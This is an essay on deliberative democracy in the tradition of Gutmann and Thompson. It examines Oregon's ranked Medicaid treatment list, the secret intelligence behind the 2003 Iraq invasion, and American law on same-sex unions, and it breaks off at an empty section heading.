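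Oregon's formula ranked capping a tooth above an appendectomy. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* describes the gap as large, although the two treatments were in about the same part of the list. Either way, the result is hard to defend. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan for the state, report in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that every commissioner found the ranking unacceptable. They explain that the formula could measure the cost of treating a condition but not how important it was to treat it, so cheap remedies for minor complaints, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, outranked more expensive treatment for serious illnesses.

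### The second method

The commission replaced the formula with a procedure in three steps:

1. It sorted the pairs into 17 categories and ranked the categories. Each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 on its value to society, its value to a person who might need it and its place in a basic package. Infertility treatment, for example, might get 10 for its value to the individual but only 2 for its value to society. Staff weighted the scores and averaged them.
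2. Within each category, it ranked the pairs by net benefit, without dividing by cost.
3. Commissioners moved by hand any item whose position seemed unreasonable, considering cost, public health and the consequences of leaving the condition untreated.

The final list had 709 items. Appendectomy was in the first category, for treatments that prevent death and allow full recovery, and repairing decayed teeth was in the tenth.

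This method still adds up scores, and a defender of aggregation could say that the first formula merely counted the wrong preferences. Survey respondents rated how bad a symptom was, but were not asked whether saving a life should come before many small benefits. Their answers to that question might have put appendectomy first. But someone would have needed a reason to treat those answers as relevant, and the formula could not provide one.

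Reciprocity supports ranking appendectomies above tooth caps. A patient who is refused a tooth cap can accept that somebody else would otherwise die, but nobody can expect a patient with appendicitis to accept death so that sixty-one other people can have better teeth, even if the total benefit is greater. The commission did not argue in these terms, but its first category has this effect.

### The rounds

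Gutmann and Thompson call the process the reiteration of deliberation. *The purpose of deliberative democracy, conclusion* describes its stages: leaders present proposals, citizens respond, leaders revise, citizens react, and the stages recur. In their account of Oregon, the commission published its cost-benefit list and the public protested. The commission then held community meetings and presented a revised list that most observers thought better.

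According to its own report, however, the commission had gathered the public's values before it concluded that a cost-benefit ranking did not reflect them. The 1989 law already called for community meetings, and the civic group Oregon Health Decisions ran 47 across the state. The meetings produced 13 values, including prevention, equity and community compassion, but nobody quantified or ranked them. The commission also held 12 public hearings, which more than 1,500 people attended. The case is therefore weaker evidence that citizens corrected the formula by deliberating about it. The commissioners rejected the formula on their own judgement, and used what they had heard from citizens to build and defend its replacement.

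The next round fits Gutmann and Thompson's description better. In 1992 the first Bush administration refused Oregon's request for federal approval because, it said, the list undervalued the lives of people with disabilities. Respondents to the telephone survey had rated life in a wheelchair controlled by someone else as very bad. Under the net-benefit formula, a treatment that saved a patient's life but left him in such a wheelchair would therefore score lower than one that restored another patient to full health. The disabled patient could fairly ask why other people's dread of his condition should weaken his claim to treatment.

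Bodenheimer thinks the federal grounds were somewhat questionable, and some Oregonians suspected that President Bush did not want to approve rationing in an election year. The commission removed the survey results and ranked the items by another method, but 85 percent of them stayed in almost the same place. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, and it began in February 1994.

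This revision weakened public reasoning about the ranking. DiPrete and Coffman say that without the survey, the commissioners relied more on their collective judgement, which brought back many of the public's values. But outsiders could check the survey and object to it, as the federal lawyers did, whereas it is harder to object to values that eleven people have absorbed from meetings and applied by hand.

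Later rounds were more routine. The commission revised the list every two years, and moved cochlear implants up when evidence of their results improved. In 2006 it re-ranked the whole list, giving maternity care and prevention the greatest weight and using cost only to break ties. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview* records four sets of community meetings over the programme's life.

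### Four demands on a reason

In health care, Gutmann and Thompson ask for reasons that are accessible, moral, respectful and revisable. Oregon's list helps illustrate what each of these requirements means.

- *Accessible.* Patients must be able to understand why the state will not pay. "Treatment prevents death with full recovery" is easier to follow than a sum of weighted probabilities, but experts could have explained the sum too.
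- *Moral.* The reason has to appeal to a principle that others can share. A tight budget explains why the state must refuse something, but not why it should refuse this patient.
- *Respectful.* Those who decide should answer the losing side's claim on its merits. The commission described its lowest categories, which included infertility treatment, as "valuable to certain individuals", and so did not tell a childless couple that their loss was trivial.
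- *Revisable.* New evidence or a better argument must be able to change the decision, as it did for cochlear implants.

The first list met some of these demands. Gutmann and Thompson call it a good-faith attempt to maximise welfare, which is a moral aim, and the commission could and did revise it. Its weakness was that greater total welfare does not adequately justify the list to someone who dies as a result of it.

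Actuaries priced eleven possible packages, and the legislature, on a commission's recommendation, voted to fund the list down to item 587. No argument could show that the line belonged at 587 rather than 580, so the decision depended on these procedures. Gutmann and Thompson count this reliance on other procedures partly as an advantage, because their theory endorses no single procedure and so does not have to defend whatever that procedure produces. That is a fair point about bad outcomes, but it leaves open which procedure to use. Oregon's division of labour between commission and legislature was a sensible answer, because legislators who wanted to save money had to move the line for everyone and could not quietly drop one unpopular group's treatment.

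The vote also achieved what the meetings could not, because legislators found more money for the programme when they saw which treatments the projected budget would eliminate.

### Rationing for the poor

Gutmann and Thompson think the worst flaw in the plan was that it would ration care only for people on low incomes, not how it ordered the list. Some poor citizens would lose treatment so that other poor citizens could have it, while well-off Oregonians, including most of the people deciding which treatments to fund, would keep their insurance. Al Gore, then a senator, accused the state of rationing care to "its poorest women and children". This was fairly accurate, since the law exempted Medicaid patients who were elderly, blind or disabled.

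Some participants saw the unfairness, but to object to it they had to appeal to a principle of justice that not everyone shared and ask for a larger health budget. The budget was not on the agenda of the community meetings, where people could only rank treatments within a fixed sum. Gutmann and Thompson still credit the process with exposing the injustice, and say that the increase in the budget lessened it somewhat.

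The plan's supporters reasonably replied that Oregon already rationed care by excluding people. Before the reform, Medicaid covered only 57 percent of residents below the poverty level, and the plan added more than 100,000 people. Everyone enrolled gained dental care and transplants. An uninsured labourer could readily accept a limited package when the alternative was no coverage. The reformers had also meant the list to set a minimum for all Oregonians, with employers required to provide it, but the state applied it only to public programmes.

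In practice the limits were mild. Treatments below the line accounted for about a tenth of medical spending, and the managed-care plans that served 87 percent of patients could pay for them anyway. One plan approved a $75,000 transplant of unproven value for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour. But this does not answer the original complaint, because the people who set a limit may be unwilling to accept it for their own families even if it improves on the old system.

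### Who was in the room

The second failure Gutmann and Thompson admit is that the poor citizens whom the list would affect most were largely absent. Bodenheimer reports that two thirds of those at the community forums were health care providers, two thirds were college graduates, and 5 percent were Medicaid recipients. The organisers of the separate public hearings had tried to reach poor citizens. Volunteers went door to door to encourage attendance, and the state mailed notices with people's Medicaid cards. Groups representing Medicaid patients also took an active part.

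Two critics of deliberative democracy argue that better attendance would not be enough. In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders draws on research about American juries, where higher-status members tend to talk more and have more influence. If people listen to a speaker because he sounds educated and sure of himself, a rule that the best argument should win will favor him even when his argument is not the best. In "Communication and the Other" (1996), the philosopher Iris Marion Young adds that the accepted style of argument favors speech that is assertive, orderly and calm, so people who have learned to speak in other ways seem to have less to say.

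Oregon's meetings illustrate the worry. The organisers asked participants to express themselves "in the first person plural", as members of a community with a shared interest in health care. The request is reasonable for a surgeon who might otherwise defend his own specialty. But a Medicaid patient surrounded by doctors may first need to say what has happened to her, and having to say "we" makes this harder. Sanders proposes testimony as an alternative, in which people describe their own experience without having to show that it serves a common aim. Young would include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling alongside argument.

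One reply is that bargaining and lobbying favor the confident and well connected at least as much. In *The purpose of deliberative democracy, part 2*, Thompson and Gutmann call for forums to include as many excluded voices as possible, because this exposes moral grievances that contests of power suppress. They accept that it may also intensify the conflict. Inclusion helps people get into the forum, but it does little for a speaker whom the others hear politely and then ignore.

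A better reply is to deny that reasons have to be dispassionate. Krause, in *How Deliberation Feels*, argues that the usual contrast between reason and feeling is mistaken. She cites studies of patients with damage to brain areas associated with emotion, who can compare the pros and cons of several actions but cannot choose one. A consideration moves someone to a decision only if it connects with something he cares about. For Krause, reciprocity therefore involves communicating appropriate sentiments and appealing to concerns that citizens share. She still wants impartiality, and thinks some feelings, such as those that impede impartiality, have no place in a public decision.

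In 1993, for example, the US Senate was about to renew a patent on an emblem containing a Confederate flag. Carol Moseley Braun, its only Black member, spoke angrily about what the flag meant to the descendants of slaves, and the Senate reversed itself. Her anger was part of the argument because it showed her colleagues that what they had taken for a formality was a serious injury. Anyone could understand the reason once she had given it.

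Testimony alone does not show whose treatment should come first. Coby Howard's death exposed a real fault in Oregon's system, but every treatment below the line has a patient who could tell a moving story. The commission found that testimony at its hearings was generally not useful for measuring how well treatments worked, though it did convey people's needs. Speakers asked for dental care, prevention and treatment for mental illness and addiction. Preventive care then ranked high on the list, and the commission recommended adding mental health and addiction services to it from 1993. Testimony seems to have worked here as Gutmann and Thompson would wish, by giving the commissioners reasons they had to weigh against others.

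The evidence on who speaks and who is listened to is mixed. Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017), in *The Prospects & Limits of Deliberative Democracy*, present two views. Arthur Lupia and Anne Norton argue that inequality is always present in a discussion and that the outcome reproduces it. Alice Siu examined data from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefings and talks in small moderated groups, and found far less distortion than critics expect. Fishkin devised these polls and Siu has worked on them with him, so both have an interest in the result. Fishkin and Mansbridge acknowledge that nobody had yet systematically compared the effects of inequality across designs.

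Some experimental work suggests that the design of a discussion strongly affects who speaks. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) had groups of five discuss how to distribute money. Women spoke much less than men when they were outnumbered and the majority decided, but the gap disappeared when such groups had to be unanimous. This result and Siu's do not vindicate Oregon's forums, which took whoever turned up, but they suggest that a state could reduce the inequality by drawing participants at random, choosing the decision rule carefully and recruiting more of the people the decision affects.

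### The end of the ranked list

By January 1, 2027, Oregon will lose its power to refuse treatment because of its rank. The list has always depended on a federal waiver of ordinary Medicaid rules, and the terms agreed in 2022 end the relevant part of that waiver. In *Prioritized List of Health Services Moves from Waiver to State Plan Authority* (2022), the Oregon Health Authority presented this as a sign of success, saying that the process no longer needed testing and that the list would go on guiding coverage. But in a letter to legislators, the Oregon Health Authority (2026) said that the state had to stop ranking services on a single list and stop using a funding line to deny them.

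Defenders of the list dispute how much of it has to go. Pac/West Lobby Group's *Death of the Oregon Health Plan?* (2026) quotes a January 2026 federal reply that Oregon may "continue to use the prioritized list to guide medical necessity criteria". The lobbyists and the state agency can both be right, because the list may inform a judgement about what a patient needs even if its ranking no longer justifies a refusal. *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025), by COHO, a coalition of health plans, reports that six of eleven members of an advisory group voted to keep the list intact if the law allowed.

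From 2027 Oregon will have to cover all medically necessary services in the categories that federal law makes mandatory. The Oregon Health Authority promises that members will keep their current benefits, except for treatments that new evidence shows to be harmful or ineffective. It also says that treatment for more conditions, such as fibromyalgia, will qualify. A commission that reviews medical evidence will still help the agency set the criteria.

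Ending the ranking is plainly better for a patient with fibromyalgia, because a state that refuses her a treatment will owe her a reason about her own case, and she can appeal. But Bodenheimer pointed out in 1997 that most insurers already covered whatever was "medically necessary" and left their medical directors to decide what that meant. Oregon's list, by contrast, let any citizen see how the state ranked treatments and argue about the order. Money will still be limited after the ranking ends, and it will be harder to see who goes untreated because of that limit.

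## The Iraq war: secret evidence and the people a decision binds

Oregon published its formula and its list, so anyone could check how the state ranked treatments. Before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, George W. Bush's administration asked citizens to accept a war partly on evidence it would not show them. Gutmann and Thompson open *What Deliberative Democracy Means* with this case, although most democracies leave the decision to go to war largely to presidents and prime ministers.

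From October 2002 the administration argued for war in Congress and then at the United Nations. It claimed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction or could soon have them, and that he had supported terrorists who might strike America again. It also said that he tyrannised his own people and destabilised the Middle East. Almost nobody denied that the world would be better off without him in power, but critics doubted that he was an imminent threat and wanted to try everything short of war first.

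Gutmann and Thompson do not consider the debate before the Iraq war good deliberation. Each side suspected the other of partisan motives, and Gutmann and Thompson think the critics were probably right that no amount of argument would have prevented the war. Their modest claim is that, because the government had given reasons, its critics could later hold it to those reasons. The reasons were also mostly accessible. Bush implied that God was on his side, but unlike the Tennessee parents he did not rest his case on that. Anyone can understand the claim that a country has chemical weapons, and can assess it if given the evidence.

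### When evidence may stay secret

Gutmann and Thompson's publicity requirement allows a government to rely on secret evidence if there are good reasons for the secrecy and if citizens get a chance to challenge the evidence later.

The first condition resembles a test that Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. The test applies to the principle, not to every detail of the action. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would give the suspects time to leave, but they can openly defend a policy of surprise raids. A government can also say publicly that it conceals informants' names because they might otherwise be killed. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick went further, and thought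 that secrecy could sometimes make an action right and that people should keep this opinion itself comparatively secret. Gutmann and Thompson's first condition rules out keeping that opinion secret, because citizens must at least know why the government is withholding something.

Kant's test depends on what an ideally rational public would think, whereas Gutmann and Thompson's second condition requires that real people eventually examine the evidence itself.

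In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons and gave the public a shorter paper. They had good reason to withhold their sources, but the public paper also left out many of their doubts. In the estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau had written that the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive programme to acquire nuclear weapons. Publishing that judgement would not have exposed an informant, and the government published it in July 2003, after the invasion. The first condition therefore justified withholding the sources but not the disagreement.

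Official investigations later challenged the estimate. In July 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee reported that most of the estimate's key judgements were overstated or unsupported by the intelligence. That autumn the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States had sent to look for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart its nuclear programme. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb said the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons.

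The second condition was formally met, largely before the presidential election of November 2004. But the Survey Group could search Iraq freely only because American troops had occupied it. The government had already used the evidence to justify the invasion that made this search possible, and nobody could undo the invasion.

Some of the evidence could have been tested sooner. The administration gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents that supposedly recorded an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the war began, the agency's director told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. Gutmann and Thompson say only that an earlier challenge would have served deliberative democracy better. The Niger case supports a stricter rule: a government that cannot show its evidence to the public must, before going to war, show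 it to someone independent who can test it.

Congress could have checked some of the secret evidence on the public's behalf. Members were free to read the full intelligence estimate in a secure room, but the *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee and had urged his colleagues to read it, voted against the war.

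Gutmann and Thompson add that when a main reason for war turns out to be false, or worse, deceptive, people can question both the government's justification and its respect for citizens. The early inquiries did little to settle whether officials had deceived anyone. The Silberman–Robb commission found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but its mandate did not cover how officials then used the intelligence. The Senate committee did not report on that until June 2008, when Bush had already been re-elected and had seven months left in office. It found that officials' statements about weapons generally reflected the faulty intelligence, though they often left out the uncertainties, and that the intelligence did not support their suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners.

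### Tubes, laboratories and trust in experts

Much of the argument was technical. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy believed they were for artillery rockets. Few citizens could have judged for themselves which view was right.

Gutmann and Thompson set two requirements for relying on experts. An understandable explanation was the easier one to meet here. The tubes had the same dimensions as those in a rocket Iraq already made, and a reader who knows nothing about uranium can see why that matters.

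The public paper did poorly on the other requirement, which was to give citizens independent grounds for trust. It said that a minority of specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that this minority included the government's leading experts on centrifuges. Citizens needed to know who the dissenters were to decide whom to trust.

The intelligence agencies' record gave citizens little reason to trust them. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, which made them anxious not to do so again. Scrutiny by other experts worked for the claim about the tubes, at least inside the government, but it failed for the claim about mobile biological laboratories, which Secretary of State Colin Powell presented to the Security Council in February 2003. The laboratory claim came chiefly from an Iraqi defector known as Curveball. German intelligence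 controlled access to him, and some CIA officers doubted his story, but their doubts never reached Powell. Many Americans trusted Powell personally, but that trust could not replace questioning the defector.

By these criteria, citizens had better grounds for trusting the UN inspectors, who were independent of Washington and had found no stockpiles by March 2003. Supporters of the war could answer that Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme from earlier inspectors until 1995. That was a fair reason to doubt that the inspectors had found everything, but not to think that the CIA knew better.

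### What American officials owed Iraqis

Iraqis could not vote for the American officials who decided on the invasion, but they could still be those officials' moral constituents. In Gutmann and Thompson's example of exported toxic waste, the exporting country's officials give no orders to the foreigners who live with the waste, so being harmed by a decision can apparently be enough to make someone a moral constituent. This reading needs a limit, because a large country's budget or interest rates affect people almost everywhere.

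Iraqis were bound by the decision to invade on both a narrow and a broad reading of "bound". The coalition used force on them in the invasion, and an American-led body, the Coalition Provisional Authority, then governed them by decree until June 2004.

American officials could not have been accountable to Iraqis through a vote on the war, because Iraqis could not vote freely under Saddam Hussein. In October 2002 his government announced that he had won 100 percent of the votes in a referendum on his rule. But the officials still owed Iraqis a reason addressed to them. A threat to the United States may be a good reason for Americans, but a family in Baghdad could ask why it should endure bombing to make Americans safer. The family might accept that a country may defend itself against a real and imminent attack, but it had much less reason to accept a preventive war based on doubtful evidence.

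The argument from tyranny was easier to justify to Iraqis, and many Kurds and Shia Muslims had suffered enough under Hussein to welcome it. But it supported an invasion only if Iraqis would be better off afterwards, so anyone who relied on it owed them an explanation of how the invaders would keep order and hand back power. The looting of Baghdad in April 2003, which American troops did little to stop, suggests that nobody had worked this out properly.

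Iraqis also needed a way to reply. Iraq's ambassador answered Powell at the Security Council, but he represented the government, not the people it ruled. American officials listened to exile groups, some of which had long campaigned for Hussein's removal. Iraqis inside the country who opposed both Hussein and an invasion could hardly say so safely, though that was not Washington's fault.

After Hussein fell, that excuse no longer applied. In May 2003 the Authority dissolved the Iraqi army by order, which put several hundred thousand men out of work. It also exempted coalition troops from Iraqi courts. Host governments often agree to such exemptions, but here the occupying power granted itself one.

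American officials can owe their first loyalty to Americans and still accept the principle, because answering to foreigners does not require giving foreigners' interests equal weight. A more serious difficulty is that moral constituents who cannot vote have no way to sanction officials themselves. They depend on voters, courts or other governments to take up their complaints. Gutmann and Thompson observe, however, that people who disagreed about the invasion could still cooperate on rebuilding Iraq, so an American who had opposed the war could press for better treatment of Iraqis without first persuading its supporters that the invasion was wrong.

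### Whether closed rooms deliberate better

The case suggests that officials would have reasoned better with more outside scrutiny. In "Behind Closed Doors" (2004), the political theorist Simone Chambers argues that publicity can also make reasoning worse. Speakers tend to pander to a large audience and protect their image, which makes their arguments shallow. In private they can think aloud and concede a point, but they can also rely on narrow interests that outsiders would never accept. Chambers later told a journalist, in IVN's *Is Open Government a Barrier to Legislative Action?*, that people who deliberate behind closed doors must be prepared to give "reasons and justifications" for doing so. This is close to Gutmann and Thompson's first condition for secret evidence.

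The classic example of secret debate is the convention that wrote the US Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787. James Madison later defended the secrecy, arguing that members who had committed themselves publicly would have felt obliged to maintain their positions, whereas in private they kept an opinion only as long as it convinced them. Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, compares the convention with the French Constituent Assembly of 1789–91, which met in public. He argues that people express their interests freely in closed debate but hide them in public debate, which also gives more room to passionate speeches.

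During the bargaining in Philadelphia, states threatened to leave the Union unless they could keep slavery, and the threat worked. The people most bound by that deal were neither delegates nor voters, so holding the debates in public might not have helped them. The comparison is also limited because the two assemblies differed in size and circumstances as well as in secrecy. Elster acknowledges that the setting does not explain everything.

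In *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004), Jürg Steiner and colleagues scored speeches from ordinary parliamentary debates on an index of discourse quality. Bächtiger and Lindell describe the material as a purposive sample of plenary and committee debates from Switzerland, Germany, the United States and Britain in the late 1980s and 1990s. Politicians justified their demands more fully and appealed more to the common good in public, but treated other people's demands and arguments with more respect in closed meetings. This fits Chambers's view that each setting damages a different aspect of deliberation. But committees are also smaller than full chambers and do different work, so the results don't show that secrecy caused the whole difference.

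The same difficulty arises with a Swiss parliamentary committee that discussed an article on languages. Independent coders judged that four of its sessions came close to deliberative ideals and that one of these was "truly deliberative". The members met behind closed doors, but they also worked in a consensus system, on an issue that did not divide them sharply, and wanted a solution that every language group could accept. Bächtiger and Beste cautiously conclude that politicians can deliberate fairly well when institutions are favorable.

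The political scientist David Stasavage explains posturing with a game-theoretic model in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004). In the model, voters are unsure whether their negotiator shares their interests. If they can watch the talks, he can show his loyalty by demanding more than he thinks wise, and if both sides do this, the talks may collapse. Private talks remove this incentive, but they also make it harder for voters to discover whether he has betrayed them.

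Brian Kogelmann, a philosopher, proposes in *Secret Government* (2021) that legislators deliberate in secret, but only if outside mechanisms hold them accountable and participants are chosen by a special method. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno 2017), a dissertation that Thompson supervised, treats secrecy and transparency as complementary, with qualified duties to disclose and qualified permissions to meet in private.

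Iraq offers some support to both sides. Congress voted on the war in public less than a month before the midterm elections, when many members had reason to worry about looking weak. But the intelligence analysts worked in private and still failed to question their shared assumption that Iraq had the weapons. The Senate committee blamed their errors partly on groupthink.

### Reasons that bind insincere speakers

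Elster answers the complaint that public reasons are often insincere by pointing to what he calls the civilising force of hypocrisy. An audience expects politicians to appeal to something better than their own advantage, so a selfish politician has to find an impartial argument for what he wants. If the argument fits his interest too neatly, people become suspicious. Rich taxpayers who want a tax cut may therefore have to support one that also helps some poorer people. A politician who has committed himself to a principle looks like an opportunist if he drops it when it no longer suits him, and he may even come to believe in it. This works only if some people in the audience really care about impartiality, though Elster thinks a small number may be enough.

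His own examples show how weak the constraint can be. In the 1920s Yale wanted fewer Jewish students but did not want to announce a quota, so it adopted a policy of geographical diversity that disadvantaged applicants from New York. The pretext constrained Yale somewhat, because it could help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee, but it still let Yale do most of what it wanted.

The evidence on whether publicity changes what people say is also mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nina Eliasoph found that American activists talked about justice in private but made more self-interested arguments in public. Daniel Naurin found a similar pattern among industry lobbyists in the European Union. Activists and lobbyists are not legislators, and the members whom lobbyists represent may expect them to defend the industry openly, but the results count against any general rule that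 an audience makes people less selfish.

Elster's claim about consistency is more persuasive than his claim about motives, and the Iraq war illustrates it. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said in 2003 that the administration had chosen weapons of mass destruction as its core reason for war because everyone in the government could agree on it. Whatever other motives they had, officials had based their case on a factual claim that investigators could later show was false.

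Madison feared the same pressure to be consistent. In August 2002, before the intelligence agencies had written their estimate, Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction.

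## Same-sex unions: decisions that stay open to revision

Unlike the invasion of Iraq, a marriage law can be reversed, and American legislatures, courts and voters changed marriage laws repeatedly after 2000. During this period, Gutmann and Thompson sketched a compromise on what they call homosexual unions in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*. The state would recognise same-sex and opposite-sex unions alike and give the partners the same legal rights, but would not require any religious association to recognise either kind. The equal rights follow from nondiscrimination and civic equality, and the exemption follows from freedom of religious association. Opponents would keep the right to argue that only a man and a woman can marry.

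Gutmann and Thompson expected the compromise to dissatisfy three groups. Some citizens would want the law to forbid discrimination by every association. Others would defend the freedom of private associations to discriminate, even if they had nothing against same-sex unions. A third group would insist that the state call the unions marriages.

### From civil unions to marriage

Vermont had already tried something close to this. In December 1999 its supreme court held that the state must give same-sex couples the benefits of marriage, and left the legislature to decide how. The legislature created civil unions, which began in July 2000 as a separate status with all the rights that state law attached to marriage. Opponents put up signs reading "Take Back Vermont", and that November several legislators who had voted for the law lost their seats, but the law stayed in force.

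In *Goodridge v. Department of Public Health* (2003), Massachusetts's highest court ruled four to three that the state could not deny same-sex couples marriage. When the state senate asked whether civil unions would be enough, the court answered in February 2004 that they would not, because giving the same rights under a different name marked the couples as second-class. Weddings began that May, so one state went beyond the compromise in the same year that Gutmann and Thompson published it.

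Opponents then tried to amend the Massachusetts constitution. An amendment needs the approval of two successive legislatures and then of the voters. In March 2004 legislators voted 105–92 for an amendment that would have limited marriage to opposite-sex couples and created civil unions for same-sex couples. The next legislature rejected it 157–39 in September 2005, after thousands of same-sex couples had married. Brian Lees, the Republican leader in the senate, had co-sponsored the amendment but now voted against it because, he said, life in the state had changed only for the people who could now marry.

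But by 2012, voters elsewhere had written bans on same-sex marriage into about thirty state constitutions. In California, about 18,000 same-sex couples married in the months between a court ruling that allowed it and a November 2008 referendum that stopped it. Vermont's legislature replaced civil unions with marriage in 2009, over the governor's veto.

In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the Supreme Court required every state to license and recognise same-sex marriages. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, noting that voters or legislators in eleven states had adopted same-sex marriage. He argued that closing the debate would make the change harder for opponents to accept.

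In *Dobbs*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court should also reconsider *Obergefell*. Congress then passed the Respect for Marriage Act (2022), which requires the federal government to recognise any marriage between two people that was valid where they entered into it. States must recognise one another's same-sex marriages, but the Act does not oblige them to issue licences. Nonprofit religious organisations need not provide services or premises for a wedding. Congress also declared in the Act that reasonable and sincere people hold differing beliefs about gender in marriage, and that these people deserve respect. The Act is close to the 2004 compromise with the word "marriage" added.

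In June 2025 the Southern Baptist Convention called for *Obergefell* to be reversed. Kim Davis, a Kentucky county clerk, had refused to issue marriage licences in 2015 and owed one couple $100,000 in damages. She asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Obergefell*, but in November 2025 the Court declined to hear her case, and no justice recorded a dissent. The dispute over exemptions has also spread beyond religious bodies. In October 2025 the Texas Supreme Court amended its code of conduct to say that judges may decline to perform weddings because of a sincere religious belief.

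### Two reasons to keep decisions open

A decision or principle is provisional if it binds now but must remain open to challenge and revision. Gutmann and Thompson think that even most defenders of deliberative democracy neglect this requirement. A provisional decision has to stand for some period, and a challenge does not suspend it. Davis was free to campaign against *Obergefell*, but while it stood she could not refuse a couple their marriage licence.

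Gutmann and Thompson give two reasons for keeping decisions open to revision. First, people decide by imperfect procedures and with imperfect understanding, so even the decision that looks soundest today may look worse in light of later evidence. Lees changed his vote for this kind of reason. Second, most political decisions leave somebody defeated. The losers are more likely to accept the result if they believe they can reverse or modify it later, and they are more likely to change it if they can keep arguing.

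The argument about losers is partly a prediction, and the evidence for it is mixed. In Massachusetts, opponents had a lawful way to reverse the result, used it twice and lost. Their second amendment needed votes from only a quarter of legislators, and in 2007 it fell five short. The controversy then largely died down, as Gutmann and Thompson would expect. But *Obergefell* gave opponents in other states much less chance of reversal, and the backlash that Roberts feared did not appear for years. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 60 percent in 2015 to 71 percent in 2022. It was 68 percent in 2025, after falling sharply among Republicans, so Roberts may yet prove partly right.

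The two reasons also have different implications for when a legislature should reopen a question. If the only worry is error, it need not do so until somebody has new evidence or a new argument. But if losers need a real chance to win, they should get another vote even when they have nothing new to say.

### Revising a principle

Gutmann and Thompson hold that the principles of their own theory are provisional, just as decisions are. The principles are morally provisional, meaning people can revise them in response to new philosophical ideas, new facts or new interpretations of either. They are also politically provisional, meaning citizens and their representatives can revise them through public deliberation.

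A principle needs political as well as philosophical scrutiny, because it can be right in general and wrong in a particular case. How just a law is depends partly on what it means in the circumstances, and Gutmann and Thompson think this meaning emerges only when the people involved actually give their reasons. In Vermont, for example, the content of civic equality changed without anyone abandoning the principle. In 2000 most legislators thought equal legal rights satisfied it. By 2009 they had heard from couples who had lived in civil unions, and most now thought equality also required the name "marriage".

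Provisionality is more than open-mindedness, which a defender of any theory can practise. A utilitarian who comes to believe that equality matters more than total welfare has given up utilitarianism rather than revised it. But a deliberative democrat could replace the principle of basic opportunity and still be a deliberative democrat, because the theory includes a procedure for making that change.

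Citizens question one principle, or a few, while holding the others constant. Gutmann and Thompson give the example of a public official with a history of psychiatric trouble. The principle of publicity seems to require that citizens know about it, since it may affect how he does his job. But basic liberty protects his personal integrity, so citizens who take that liberty seriously may narrow the principle of publicity or rethink its purpose. On another occasion they might hold publicity fixed and ask how much privacy an official can claim.

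We can treat Kentucky's dispute with its clerks in the same way. If we hold equal treatment of couples fixed, we can ask how far a clerk's freedom of conscience extends. It cannot include turning couples away, but it might include keeping her own name off their licence. In 2016 the state removed clerks' names from the form. Someone who questioned equality and conscience at once would have had nothing to judge either by, which is why Gutmann and Thompson say that citizens cannot challenge all the principles together from within the theory.

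A citizen may also conclude, after careful thought, that her legislature has made the wrong decision about marriage. Gutmann and Thompson argue that a decision is legitimate if officials reach it by appropriate procedures, but that how far it is morally justified depends substantially on how well people deliberated before and after the vote. She can therefore obey the law as legitimate and still argue that it is unjust.

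Gutmann and Thompson treat even the value of deliberation as provisional and would limit the practice if public argument showed that it interfered with more important ends.

### Settled questions

Gutmann and Thompson count slavery as settled because the case against it has met the challenge of deliberation and there is no reason to think it would fail now. A person who wants to reopen a settled question therefore has to show that one of these conditions does not hold. She might show that the earlier debate was defective because it left out people bound by the decision or relied on evidence nobody could check, or she might produce a fact or argument that the debate did not consider. Disliking the result is not enough, even if a new majority dislikes it too.

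A rule's age does not make it settled either. The restriction of marriage to a man and a woman was very old in 1972, when two men from Minnesota asked the Supreme Court to review the state's refusal to marry them. The Court dismissed their appeal in one sentence, for want of a substantial federal question. Hardly anyone in power had ever asked gay citizens for their objections to the rule, so it had not yet met any challenge, and couples were entitled to raise one.

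It is harder to say whether same-sex marriage is now settled. Americans have argued about it for more than twenty years in courts, legislatures and referendums. Opponents made the testable prediction that it would weaken marriage in general, but researchers from RAND and UCLA reviewed 96 studies in 2024 and found no evidence of such harm. In *What Is Marriage?* (2012), Robert George and two co-authors argue that marriage is by its nature a union of a man and a woman. Their argument does not rest on revelation, so it is an accessible reason, and no study of divorce rates could refute it. George remains free to repeat it, but the public has already heard it at length, so repeating it would not justify reopening the question.

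An opponent can reply that *Obergefell* ended the debate early in most states, so the question never faced a full challenge there. That complaint was fair in 2015 but has been weaker since 2022, when Congress debated the matter and passed its own law with votes from both parties. Equal legal rights for same-sex couples seem close to settled in Gutmann and Thompson's sense, although the exemptions for religious objectors plainly are not.

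### What keeps a decision revisable

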